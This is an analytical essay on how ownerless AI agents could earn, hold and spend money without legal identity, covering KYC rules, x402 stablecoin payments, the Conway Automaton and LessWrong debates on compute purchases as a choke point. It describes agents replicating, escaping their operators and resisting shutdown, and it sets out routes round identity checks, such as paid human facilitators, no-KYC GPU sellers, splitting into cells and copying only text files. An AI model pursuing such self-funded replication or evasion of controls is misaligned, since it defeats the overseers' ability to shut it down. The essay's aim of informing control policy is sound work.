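# Transaction costs for AI agents that earn and spend without legal identity

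## How an AI agent without an owner would earn, hold and spend money

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Nearly all such agents work for a person or company that starts them, pays for their computing power and is responsible for what they do. An ownerless agent would run, earn and spend without such a person or company, and it would stop when it could no longer pay its bills.

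An AI agent without an owner would also lack legal identity, the status of a person or registered company that can hold accounts, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Banks, card networks and many sellers of computing power deal only with customers who have that status. The agent would therefore face extra transaction costs, meaning the fees, seizures, delays and mark-ups between earning money and using it. The size of these costs affects whether people can keep control of such agents, because an agent that can buy its own computing power can keep running after the people who launched it are gone. It probably could not do so if it lost most of its income to these costs.

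### Where an ownerless agent could come from

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case, an AI system that finds funding, pays its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the system's lack of "addressability", which means having a stable point at which others can identify an actor, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. A person has a body, a name and a government document for this purpose, and a company has a registration, a designated agent and a headquarters, but an ownerless agent has at most a cryptographic key.

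Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a self-sovereign agent more strictly in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. It works without real-time human oversight, acquires and spends its own resources, copies itself between machines so that no single party can easily shut it down, and changes its own strategies or code as conditions change. They describe four levels of progress toward such an agent. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and money. A Level 2 agent controls its own funds and earns at least what it spends, but it still depends on a particular host or on an account that requires identity, so closing that account stops the agent however much money it has. Level 3 adds copying across hosts, and Level 4 adds self-modification. Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed. An agent could lose its owner well before Level 4,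 though, and from Level 2 upward it would have money to manage.

A developer might release an ownerless agent on purpose, which Qu and colleagues call "launch-and-detach". They expect some people to do this as an open-ended experiment, much as others launched Bitcoin or the GNU free-software project. Developers who want a profit have reason to keep a financial tie to the agent, and Qu and colleagues think early agents will more likely share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. Such an agent still has a developer who can open accounts.

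An agent can also end up without an owner by being abandoned. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, describes how this could happen. The owner dies, loses the cryptographic keys or belongs to an online collective that drifts apart, and the change is not recorded on the blockchain, the shared ledger of cryptocurrency transfers. The agent keeps trading and paying for servers. In this scenario it stops only when its wallet is empty, and it starts again if anyone adds money. Some parts of the scenario already exist. Hu and Fangting point to Spore.fun, launched in 2024, where language-model agents hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successors. Qu and colleagues are more critical of such agents because most depend on a single source of income,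 typically the sale of novelty "meme coins", which one change of platform policy could end.

An agent might also escape by copying itself to machines that its operator does not control. The copying that Qu and colleagues describe at Level 3 is ordinary cloud administration that developers want to happen. An escaping agent would have to do the same against its operator's wishes, and somebody would have to pay for the server. It may begin with no money and with its operator looking for it, whereas a released agent may start with a full wallet. An abandoned agent may inherit accounts in its owner's name, which work until a bank or a host asks a question only the owner can answer.

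A wallet automates an agent's payments but does not by itself make the agent autonomous, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields. The agent can pay without waiting for approval, but its operators can still shut down the servers it runs on.

### Agents that borrow a user's identity

Consumer agents that spend money are at the other extreme. OpenAI launched its personal assistants, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them in December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user lets it access (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI gives each Dot its own cloud computer and browser (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*), so a Dot does not shop for computing power either.

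In November 2026, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Wallet, its payment system for purchases, to US subscribers on its more expensive Pro plan. In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date to stand in for the real card, and the approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), users also keep their card's existing protections in eligible disputes. The system requires a cardholder whom a bank has already identified.

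Some businesses refuse purchases by these agents even when a cardholder vouches for them. Constantin reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets, that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and that OpenAI expects some fraud-detection systems to decline legitimate purchases. Banks also worry that a customer may deny having authorised an agent's purchase, as Fortune (2026) reported when Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June.

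Owned agents may soon buy computing power too. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents could eventually use authenticated payment credentials to buy more inference (the running of a trained model) within limits set by the user. The purchase would look much like an ownerless agent's, except that the account would be in a person's name.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that AIs would run and that could hold property, make contracts and litigate in its own name. Identifiable humans would have to own the corporation, so the proposal would give legal identity to agents with owners but not to ownerless ones.

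### One dollar on its way to a processor

Suppose an ownerless agent receives one dollar, either from a customer for writing software or from a victim it has tricked. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent working to maximise revenue may discover that illicit work pays better. The dollar has to get from the payer to a firm that rents out processors, and the agent's lack of legal identity can add costs at four steps: opening an account, keeping the balance, converting it and buying the computing power.

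To receive the dollar by card or bank transfer, the agent needs an account. The account provider runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check to verify the customer's identity before or during service. In the US, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a bank to obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, from an individual, a date of birth before opening an account. The bank must then verify enough of this to form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". A company can show its articles of incorporation or a business licence. The bank must also have procedures for when verification fails, including when to refuse an account, close one or file a report of suspicious activity.

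Governments require these checks so that investigators can trace money to a person. The sample notice in the US rule gives the purpose as fighting terrorist funding and money laundering. Arbel and colleagues also describe KYC rules as a way to tie transactions to identifiable people. Other countries have comparable rules because the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets a common standard. FATF leaves each country to implement the standard through measures suited to its own circumstances (FATF 2012, last updated June 2026).

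Under the US rule, a "customer" is either a person that opens an account or an individual who opens one for an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club (FindLaw, *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions*). On a plain reading, anyone who opened an account for an ownerless agent would become the customer. That person would be a facilitator, meaning someone with legal identity who is paid to lend that identity, hold accounts or move money for someone else. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that agents already depend on a human intermediary for a bank account, legal identity or cryptographic keys, and that a shell company or trust does not remove this need because it still has human directors or beneficiaries. A facilitator costs money and may also keep the agent's money, because the agent cannot sue to recover it.

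An agent can lose money after receiving it. A platform may close the agent's account, or a payer may dispute a card payment and have it reversed (a chargeback), as a scam victim has good reason to do. The agent could instead hold a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency token whose issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. But issuers can freeze tokens, and Hu and Fangting count such freezes among the few controls that would still work on an agent that nobody can switch off. An ownerless agent whose money is frozen cannot send in documents, complain to a regulator or go to court in its own name, as a person could.

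The dollar may also be in a form the seller of computing power will not take. An agent with stablecoins may face a seller who wants a card, and one with stolen bank money needs to break the link to the theft before it can spend safely. The conversion fee is the share of income the agent gives up to obtain money the seller will accept. For criminal income, the conversion is laundering, which disguises where the money came from. A laundering step is one operation, such as moving the money abroad or breaking its trail. A complete laundering cycle is all the steps needed to make the money appear to have a legal origin. A laundering price may cover either a single step or a complete cycle, so comparing prices requires knowing which one each covers.

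The agent's money ends up with a seller of processor time. If the cheapest sellers require proof of identity, the agent must buy from others. The compute premium is the percentage by which computing power costs more for a buyer who cannot provide that proof. Not every dollar incurs all four costs. For example, a customer might pay stablecoin directly into the agent's wallet, and the agent might spend it through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests in stablecoin without opening an account. Qu and colleagues base much of their argument on such payments.

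### The break-even condition and the costs it omits

An agent funds itself, in Qu and colleagues' account, when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue over a period such as a day or a week, and E[R] is its expected value, the average of the possible revenues weighted by their probabilities. The terms on the right are costs over the same period.

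- C_inf is the cost of inference: calls to a language model, or the processors on which the agent runs a model itself.
- C_tool is the cost of external tools and of language-model services that the agent reaches over the internet. It overlaps somewhat with C_inf.
- C_cloud is the cost of renting servers and storage.
- C_tx is the transaction cost, which Qu and colleagues define as "fees paid for cryptocurrency transactions".
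- C_retry is the cost of failure: the model calls and tool use that the agent wastes on attempts that it has to repeat.

Despite its name, the fourth term, C_tx, counts only network fees, the charges for recording a cryptocurrency transfer on a blockchain. Xu puts these at fractions of a cent on the newer networks. With C_tx that small, the inequality mostly compares revenue with the ordinary price of computing and tools. It has no term for a facilitator's pay, a frozen balance, a chargeback, a conversion fee or a compute premium. Qu and colleagues write that agents without a natural person's identity face significant challenges with traditional banking, and they list account suspension among the risks that deployed agents run, but they don't estimate what these obstacles cost.

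The inequality omits several costs. Chargebacks, seizures and conversion fees would reduce revenue before the agent can spend it, facilitators would add a separate cost, and a compute premium would raise C_inf and C_cloud. Together they would raise the break-even ratio, which is the revenue an agent needs to cover all its costs, divided by what its compute would cost at ordinary prices.

Whether the increase matters depends on the agent's profit margin. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model from the company MiniMax that reportedly costs about one dollar an hour to run. The two figures come from different systems, and the developer presumably had accounts to receive the money, but together they give a simple example. Running continuously for a week at that rate would cost $168, leaving $32, or 16% of revenue.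 An ownerless agent with these finances would fail if it lost more than 16% of its income before paying for computing. If it earned $2,000 a week on the same costs, it could lose nine-tenths of its income and still pay for its servers. Whether an ownerless agent can cover its costs may therefore depend on the size of the costs missing from the inequality.

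## The view that cryptocurrency makes legal identity unnecessary

One answer to the break-even problem is that the missing costs are close to zero. An agent that earns stablecoin and spends it with sellers who take stablecoin doesn't need a bank account, so no bank checks its identity. No cardholder can reverse a payment, and the agent has no currency to convert. Its only transaction cost is the network fee, which Qu and colleagues already count.

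People who hold this view have different aims. Xu wants AI agents to become the economic peers of humans. Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents soon and want governments to prepare for them. Sigil Wen, the developer of the Conway project, has released software that anyone can use to try to make such an agent.

### A key in place of a name

A cryptocurrency wallet works with a pair of cryptographic keys. Anyone can send money to the address that goes with the public key, and whoever holds the private key can sign transfers out. Software can generate both keys in a moment without anyone's permission. Xu calls this permissionless participation and contrasts it with the identity checks of banks and card networks. Qu and colleagues add that nobody can disable a wallet under the blockchain's own rules. However, a stablecoin's issuer can still freeze the tokens in it.

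An agent without legal identity also cannot sue a customer who refuses to pay. Xu's solution is the smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and releases it when set conditions are met. Suppose one agent hires another to run a computation. The first deposits the fee in the contract, the second submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and pays. Neither agent has to trust the other or go to court. But the method works only if software can check the result. Someone would have to judge much of the freelance work an agent might sell, because no such proof exists for whether an article reads well or a logo suits the client.

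Cryptocurrency has a clearer advantage in very small payments. Xu imagines an agent paying a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that card networks cannot handle such sums. Stripe charges US merchants a standard 2.9% plus 30 cents for an online card payment, so the fee on a 5.5-cent purchase would be more than five times the price. The money also commonly takes one to three business days to arrive.

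The agent then needs somewhere to spend its stablecoin. Qu and colleagues point to services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency and to newer cloud companies that rent out servers the same way. But a seller can take stablecoin and still require an account, so accepting cryptocurrency doesn't necessarily mean accepting unidentified customers.

### How an x402 payment works

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402 in May 2025. The protocol now has its own foundation with 40 members, among them Visa, Mastercard and Google, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a standard reply that web servers had hardly ever used. Cloudflare's *x402*, a guide for developers, divides a payment into five steps. Here they are for an agent buying a piece of market data for one cent:

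1. The agent's software asks a server for the data.
2. The server replies with the 402 code and its terms: the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain to use and the seller's address.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer one cent and repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. The server checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
5. The server sends the data, along with confirmation of the payment.

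The agent needs a wallet for this but no account or password. In the fourth step, the server usually has an outside service check and submit the payment. The protocol's developers call this service a facilitator, but "relay" is a clearer name because it does not lend the agent an identity or hold its money. The relay also pays the network fee. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an analysis by a seller of blockchain data, puts the whole exchange at about a second.

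*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimated the network fees on 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated and that carries most x402 activity. The central estimate was $355,583 in total, or 0.26 cents per payment, but a larger sample of receipts lowered the per-payment figure to about 0.1 cents. Bitquery found that fees came to roughly a fifth of the median Base payment in August 2026. The median payment was 0.6 cents, so the fee was again about 0.1 cents.

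Relays may not cover these fees forever. The largest relay on Base began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026. Ling and colleagues date the biggest sustained fall in payments to the same day, although some heavy users were winding down that month anyway. If an agent had to pay the network fee itself, it would lose between $2 and $5 on $100 earned in payments of 5.5 cents, but only a fraction of a cent on $100 earned in a single payment.

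### Conway and the Automaton

Wen announced Conway's agent software, the Automaton, in February 2026 as "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". According to COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, the software creates its own Ethereum wallet, can rewrite its own code and starts child agents if it does well enough. The children inherit a "constitution" of three laws. The first prohibits harm, and the second requires the agent to earn its existence.

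The program requires the agent to earn money to keep running. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) explains that the agent wakes at set intervals to look for work and check its balance. It spends less when its balance is low and stops running at zero.

To keep running, such an agent must buy computing power without a person opening an account for it. Conway therefore runs a marketplace, Conway Cloud, that sells servers and inference for stablecoin without requiring an account or a KYC check. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's documentation, agents can also use leading commercial models and register web domains through it. Christopher cautioned in February that nobody had verified whether the marketplace worked at meaningful scale.

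Somebody still has to buy the servers that Conway Cloud resells. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that Wen loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, agents used them up within minutes, and Wen reached the limit on several personal credit cards trying to keep up. A card company had checked Wen's identity, so Wen was a facilitator for every agent on the system. Supporters of the view could fairly reply that one facilitator can serve thousands of agents, which makes the cost to each one small. But all those agents depend on the same few accounts, and if the original suppliers closed those accounts, every agent would lose its servers at once.

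Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the project two days after Wen's announcement. According to Christopher, Buterin argued that agents which "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI" are a step in the wrong direction, and that Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI. Nader Dabit, a software executive, replied that cryptocurrency has advanced through people releasing strange experiments before anyone understood why they mattered. Buterin's objection is about oversight and would be strongest if Automatons could pay their own bills, which the exchange does not settle.

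### What agents with wallets have earned

Wen expects earnings to follow the pattern of startup companies, in which most attempts fail and a few grow, but is vague when asked which strategies work. TBPN Digest explains that an agent with a profitable approach to prediction markets or software sales would lose its advantage by advertising it, as a human trader would. That is plausible, but it leaves no revenue figure to check. The rush for Conway's servers is also weak evidence of earnings, because the Automaton's software includes a command that lets its creator add money to the wallet.

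Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a wallet, is the best-known success. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 BBC article whose title calls it a "crypto millionaire". The agents of Spore.fun also fund themselves by issuing tokens. A rising token price can make an agent rich on paper, but it does not show that the agent could sell its holdings at that price or regularly sell a service. These tokens also depend on public attention, which is far harder to attract when many chatbots have wallets than it was for the first famous one.

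Ordinary online platforms provide better evidence that agents can do paid work. Qu and colleagues mention agents completing freelance projects from Upwork, as well as the blog-writing agent that made about $200 in a week. In both cases the money comes through a platform where the worker or writer has an account, so these examples provide little evidence about what an agent with only a wallet could earn.

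Qu and colleagues concede that an agent's running costs may exceed its revenue for now, but they argue that it would only need to succeed in one narrow line of work or in occasional bursts. Every x402 payment appears on a public blockchain, so the payment records can be searched for such lines of work.

### How much x402 trade is genuine

The payment records look encouraging at first. Grigera Naón reports figures from Chainalysis, a firm that analyses blockchains, showing that the total number of x402 payments on Base rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to over 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% were for less than ten cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis tracked received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier.

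Those deposits mostly come from developers, who give an agent an allowance and don't approve each purchase. The figures are therefore good evidence that agents can buy things with stablecoin, but an agent without an owner would have to earn the money it deposits.

The payments are also hard to count. The request for data and the reply are not recorded on the blockchain, so an x402 payment there looks the same as any other stablecoin transfer that one party signs and another submits, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains. A count of these transfers is therefore an upper limit on x402 payments. Bitquery counted $2.59 billion in such transfers across five blockchains in August 2026, but 88% of that money passed through a single contract for moving stablecoin between blockchains.

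Some x402 payments are not purchases. A relay pays the fee, so a wallet can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost. People have a reason to do this because public rankings order services by number of payments, and promoters of some tokens cite high activity.

Ling and colleagues tried to separate trade from self-dealing in payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced who had funded the buyer's wallet and where the seller sent the money afterwards. They grouped wallets into a cluster if the same unusual source had funded them or if their addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance. They counted a payment as fictitious if a wallet paid itself or if the money only circulated inside a closed cluster, and as internal if buyer and seller belonged to the same cluster but some money left it.

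Fictitious payments made up 21% of the total by number and 54% by value. Most of them came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. Internal payments made up another 64% by number and 17% by value. In one cluster, a seller took in $415,765 over 31.6 million payments and sent 98% of it back to the wallet that had funded the buyers.

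The remaining $12.8 million went to someone outside any known cluster, but only $187,861 of it demonstrably reached a seller in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services. Ling and colleagues use the $187,861 as their lower bound for genuine trade. Their upper bound of $20.3 million includes all internal payments, because a company that manages wallets for real customers could produce the same pattern. The lower bound may well be too low, since it leaves out every seller that never joined the catalogue.

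Hodge (2026) screened the records differently in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis from the blockchain firm TRM Labs. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left about half the money. Hodge then looked for payers that behaved like AI agents. The basic test required small payments of varying size. A stricter test also required months of trading and either the use of several sellers or a listing in a public registry of agents. Payers that passed accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money, and in 2026 they moved only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Hodge acknowledges that both tests would miss an agent that always buys the same thing at the same price.

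Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three payment totals for the same 30 days. For the last total, an analyst removed wash trades, which are payments between wallets under the same control. Levine invests in cryptocurrency and so has no obvious reason to make the market look small. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* also includes an adjusted total.

| Source | Coverage | Total before screening | After screening |
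|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million, of which 0.6% to 7.5% looks like AI agents |
| Visa | x402, from May 2025 | not given | $15.0 million |
| Levine | 30 days | $24 million reported, $3 million on blockchains | $1.6 million |
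| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | $0.64 million | not screened |

The rows cover different periods and use different definitions, so they don't agree, but all the totals are small for a protocol with such prominent backers. An ownerless agent with something to sell can take payment from an ordinary script or a person as well as from another AI agent, so the total matters more to it than the share that comes from AI agents. Some of the trade is certainly real, since Levine bought the data for the article through x402 for 47 cents.

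### Finding customers and suppliers

The view is right that payment itself is cheap. But no one has shown that an agent with only a wallet could find enough customers to cover its costs, or enough suppliers willing to sell to it.

Sellers already outnumber buyers. Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers on Base over the 30 days they studied, with an average payment of 5.5 cents. Payments came to less than $8 per seller, including self-dealing. According to Bitquery, the median Base seller received $2.50 in August, and two in five received less than a dollar. Ling and colleagues found that Coinbase's catalogue held 25,163 offers on Base in June 2026, with only 811 distinct recipients among them, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10.

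An agent that costs one dollar an hour to run, as in MiniMax's example, needs $744 for August. At 5.5 cents a sale, it would have to make about 13,500 sales that month, or 18 an hour. The average seller in Jin and colleagues' study made 138 sales. The median seller's $2.50 would pay for two and a half hours of running the agent.

A few sellers do much better. Bitquery found that 95 sellers on Base received at least 1,000 payments in July, and nearly all of them were still trading in August, compared with fewer than 5% of sellers with fewer than ten payments. But some of these busy sellers may be paying themselves, and the records do not show which are run by companies.

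The size of the x402 market limits how many agents could support themselves through it. Ling and colleagues' lower bound works out at $671 a day, enough to run 28 agents at a dollar an hour each if they earned all of it and had no other costs. The upper bound would be enough for about 3,000. These figures suggest that x402 alone could not yet support many agents, though agents could also earn stablecoin by trading or by selling to customers who pay their wallets directly.

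Supply is less well measured. Agents can already use x402 to buy web data, answers from models and security checks on code, but Christopher points out that buying the underlying computing power without an account is a different problem. Suppliers also come and go. When Ling and colleagues tested the 910 web hosts behind the catalogue's Base offers in June, only 474 returned a working request for payment. Hodge found that much of the money in late 2025 was consistent with the creation of meme tokens, that most of it in early 2026 went through a single payment contract, and that AI services returned only in mid-2026.

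An anonymous, self-published log from August 2026 records an agent's attempt to earn money with only a wallet. It counts about 143,000 x402 payments in one day, worth $33,667, and reports no earnings for 800 of the 1,032 sellers examined. The daily value is of the same order as the $21,302 that Jin and colleagues measured, but the number of payments is much lower than theirs. Because the log is anonymous, the studies of payment records are better evidence of how little most sellers earn. The log also lists where the agent got stuck before any payment took place, which payment records cannot show. Websites required a phone number, an email address or a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle for telling people from software), and having money in a wallet did not get the agent past these requirements.

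## The views that identity checks stop such agents, or only raise their costs

There are two alternatives to the view that a wallet is enough. The choke-point view holds that identity checks can stop an ownerless agent. The agent may be able to earn or steal money almost anywhere, but it has to spend it with sellers of computing power, who are few, visible and open to regulation. The tax view holds that a check takes some of an agent's income without stopping it, because an agent that cannot pass the check can pay a person to pass it.

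Much of the debate between these two views took place on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers discuss unfinished ideas. The participants offered opinions and rough estimates, so their discussion is more useful for seeing where they disagreed than for establishing any price.

### Payment for computing power as the weak point

The exchange began on 31 May 2024, when Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned of AI systems that could copy themselves from computer to computer, pay for their own servers and adapt to escape shutdown. Segerie, then at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, treated money as one of the main obstacles. If a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI models, costs one dollar an hour to rent, the AI must earn at least that much, continuously and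 without help. An agent that earns more can save the surplus, rent a second GPU and start a copy there. If each copy does the same, the number of agents grows exponentially. Segerie expected the growth to level off but thought the remaining agents could be as hard to get rid of as an endemic virus.

That dollar is the price for an ordinary customer. An agent that paid 50% more for the GPU and lost half its income before spending it would have to earn three dollars an hour. These percentages are illustrative, and the choke-point and tax views disagree about how large the real ones are.

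In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, did not find Segerie's scenario very compelling. He expected such agents to operate at the fringes of society, with far less computing power than the leading AI companies and with people constantly trying to shut them down. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that they would have vast amounts of skilled labour. Ngo answered that more labour would make them easier to detect. He conceded that the crimes that might fund them would be hard to stop, but thought "the 'paying for compute' part is relatively easy to stop".

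Ngo did not explain this difference. A plausible reason is that a fraudster can choose among millions of victims, whereas renting capable processors usually means dealing with a company that has premises, a bank account and something to lose. A government that wants to stop the purchases can order those companies to refuse them without finding the agent.

Segerie doubted that anyone would react. Ngo thought this would depend on scale. Agents using millions of dollars of computing power would in effect be large criminal organisations, and there are many ways to detect those. That argument is weaker for a small agent, because one GPU at a dollar an hour costs $8,760 a year, which is unlikely to attract attention. Sellers would have to check every customer to stop agents of that size. Ngo claimed that stopping the payments would be feasible, not that sellers were already doing it.

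### People who buy or sign for the agent

Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thought an agent with money could get round identity checks by recruiting people. They might buy GPUs for it or set up a sham AI start-up on its behalf. Wijk added that many places already sold or rented GPUs with minimal know-your-customer checks.

A facilitator would act as the customer on an AI agent's behalf. The seller's identity check would work as intended, because the facilitator would be a real person or a registered company with genuine documents, but the seller still might not learn who was giving the orders. Wijk did not estimate the facilitator's pay or the cost of the risk of betrayal, and so shows how identity checks could raise an agent's costs but not by how much.

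Greenblatt also doubted that governments could easily lock down legitimate sales, because they would have to control machines as small as a server with eight H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. Greenblatt guessed that a capable model might take up 5 terabytes and fit on eight to twelve of these servers. Each server would hold part of the model and pass its results for each token (a word or part of a word) to the next, so an ordinary data-centre connection between them might be enough. Another participant roughly estimated that a model twice that size would send about 32 kilobytes between servers for each token, so a connection carrying one gigabyte a second could handle at most about 30,000 tokens a second. The participant judged this borderline but probably workable.

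If these estimates are right, an agent would need a good deal of money, though it would not have to place one conspicuous order for a supercomputer. At Segerie's price of a dollar per GPU-hour, eight to twelve servers would cost $64 to $96 an hour, or about $1,500 to $2,300 a day. That is more than twice Ling and colleagues' lower bound of $671 a day for all genuine x402 trade on Base. Many agents could share one set of servers, and smaller models need far less.

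One participant reported renting three eight-GPU servers the week before without any KYC check. This suggests that at least one seller did not ask for proof of identity at that time, though the market may have changed since. The buyer may not have been anonymous, because a seller that asks for no documents may still take payment from a card in the customer's name.

Ngo and Wijk disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Wijk agreed that the world could limit the scale of rogue agents and shut them out of most of the GPU supply, but thought it might be difficult to shut all of them down. Wijk suggested that an agent could survive by splitting into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security and operations, which would partly answer Ngo's point that large operations are easy to notice. Segerie similarly argued that KYC checks by computing providers might not be enough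 if an agent could hide on laptops with help from some humans.

### Agents that copy only their text files

The debate resumed in March 2026 over agents that do not run their own model. The post *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) concerns agents built with OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work on long tasks. A few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. By comparison, the post estimates that a large model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, take up about a terabyte. To copy itself, an agent uploads its files to another server, installs the public software there and keeps sending requests to a commercial model.

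In the post's harmless example, a user called Alice tells an agent to copy itself, and the agent does so overnight through her hosting account. The agent's lack of identity makes no difference because Alice has one, but it would begin to matter if she closed the account. The agent might run for a while on free hosting, but over time it would probably have to raise money for servers and access to the model.

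Copying only text files is easy, but the agent then depends on a model provider as well as a host. The provider receives the text of every request, so it can see more of what the agent is doing than a company that only rents out processors. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies look for servers that call language models frequently, and that model providers prepare to detect and block such agents. It also suggests that financial services consider how to detect agents and when to impose stricter KYC checks on them. In the comments on the post, its author called the small number of companies with good enough models a "very powerful point of intervention".

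Stricter KYC checks would work best on cards, which the post considers relatively easy to shut down. The author was unsure how hard a cryptocurrency token would be to shut down, and thought agents might move to new tokens faster than anyone could block the old ones. The checks would also separate agents by whether a person stands behind them, which is a poor guide to how they behave. A spammer could pass the check on behalf of a spam agent, while an abandoned agent doing useful work would fail it. The post acknowledges that it may become very hard to tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones.

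One commenter under *Personality Self-Replicators* thought an agent might obtain cryptocurrency through scams and spend it on "some kind of shady API service", but doubted that the market for anonymous model access was large enough to support many such agents. The commenter said that an effective agent would need a leading model that could handle long inputs, which was expensive.

The comment gives no figures, but it raises a problem for the tax view, which assumes that more sellers will appear when agents offer more money. If anonymous access comes from a few resellers who cannot easily get more accounts, extra demand will mainly push up the price until most agents cannot pay. The commenter expected the situation to change within six to nine months, once freely downloadable models could match the leading models at the time of the comment. An agent using a downloadable model would no longer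 need a model provider's permission, but it would need GPUs, so the disagreement between Ngo and Wijk would apply again.

Another commenter warned that the worst response would be to make copying harder without eliminating the agents, and compared this to antibiotic resistance. The surviving agents would be those best able to get round the measure. Identity checks could have this effect if they only raise the agents' costs.

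The same commenter expected a parent agent with one ether, the currency of Ethereum, to give a hundredth of it to each of 100 copies rather than all of it to one, because losing one wallet would then matter little. But if every copy needed its own account, the copies would have to pay for 100 accounts. Wijk's separate cells would have the same problem. Splitting up to avoid attention or spread risk therefore raises what an agent pays for identity, but not what it pays in percentage fees.

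### Whether controls can only make such agents rarer

Qu and colleagues accept that cloud providers, platforms and governments can put up barriers to self-sovereign agents. But they argue that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread its copies over several providers or countries, and its own wallet makes it less reliant on any single institution.

An agent can avoid depending on any one institution by renting from several providers and paying from a cryptocurrency wallet. If it rents from five providers, it keeps running when one closes its account, but if all five check identity, it needs an identity that each will accept. The wallet helps only if some sellers take cryptocurrency without asking who is paying. A government could require every seller in its territory to ask, and the agent would then need sellers in countries without such a rule.

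The claim also fits poorly with the conditions that Qu and colleagues set for an agent's survival. Its expected revenue must cover its costs, and its copies can persist as a group when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start and λ_takedown is the rate at which others shut copies down. Both conditions are thresholds. Identity checks can raise costs, slow the creation of copies and speed up their removal, and if they do enough of this, the agents fall below a threshold and die out.

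A simple probability model shows how sharp the change can be. Suppose each copy starts new ones at a constant average rate, λ_spawn, and is shut down by others at a constant average rate, λ_takedown, independently of the other copies. If λ_spawn is no greater than λ_takedown, a group that begins with one copy is certain to die out eventually. If λ_spawn is greater, the probability that it dies out is λ_takedown / λ_spawn. If each copy starts an average of two new ones a month and the shutdown rate is one per copy per month, that probability is one half, or about one in a thousand for a group that begins with ten copies. Now suppose money limits copying and stricter checks double the cost of starting a copy. The spawn rate falls to one a month, and the group is certain to die out eventually, however many copies it began with.

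The model leaves out that real agents could change tactics and that investigators who caught one copy might find others. But it still shows that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, because controls that only raise costs can determine whether a group of agents survives.

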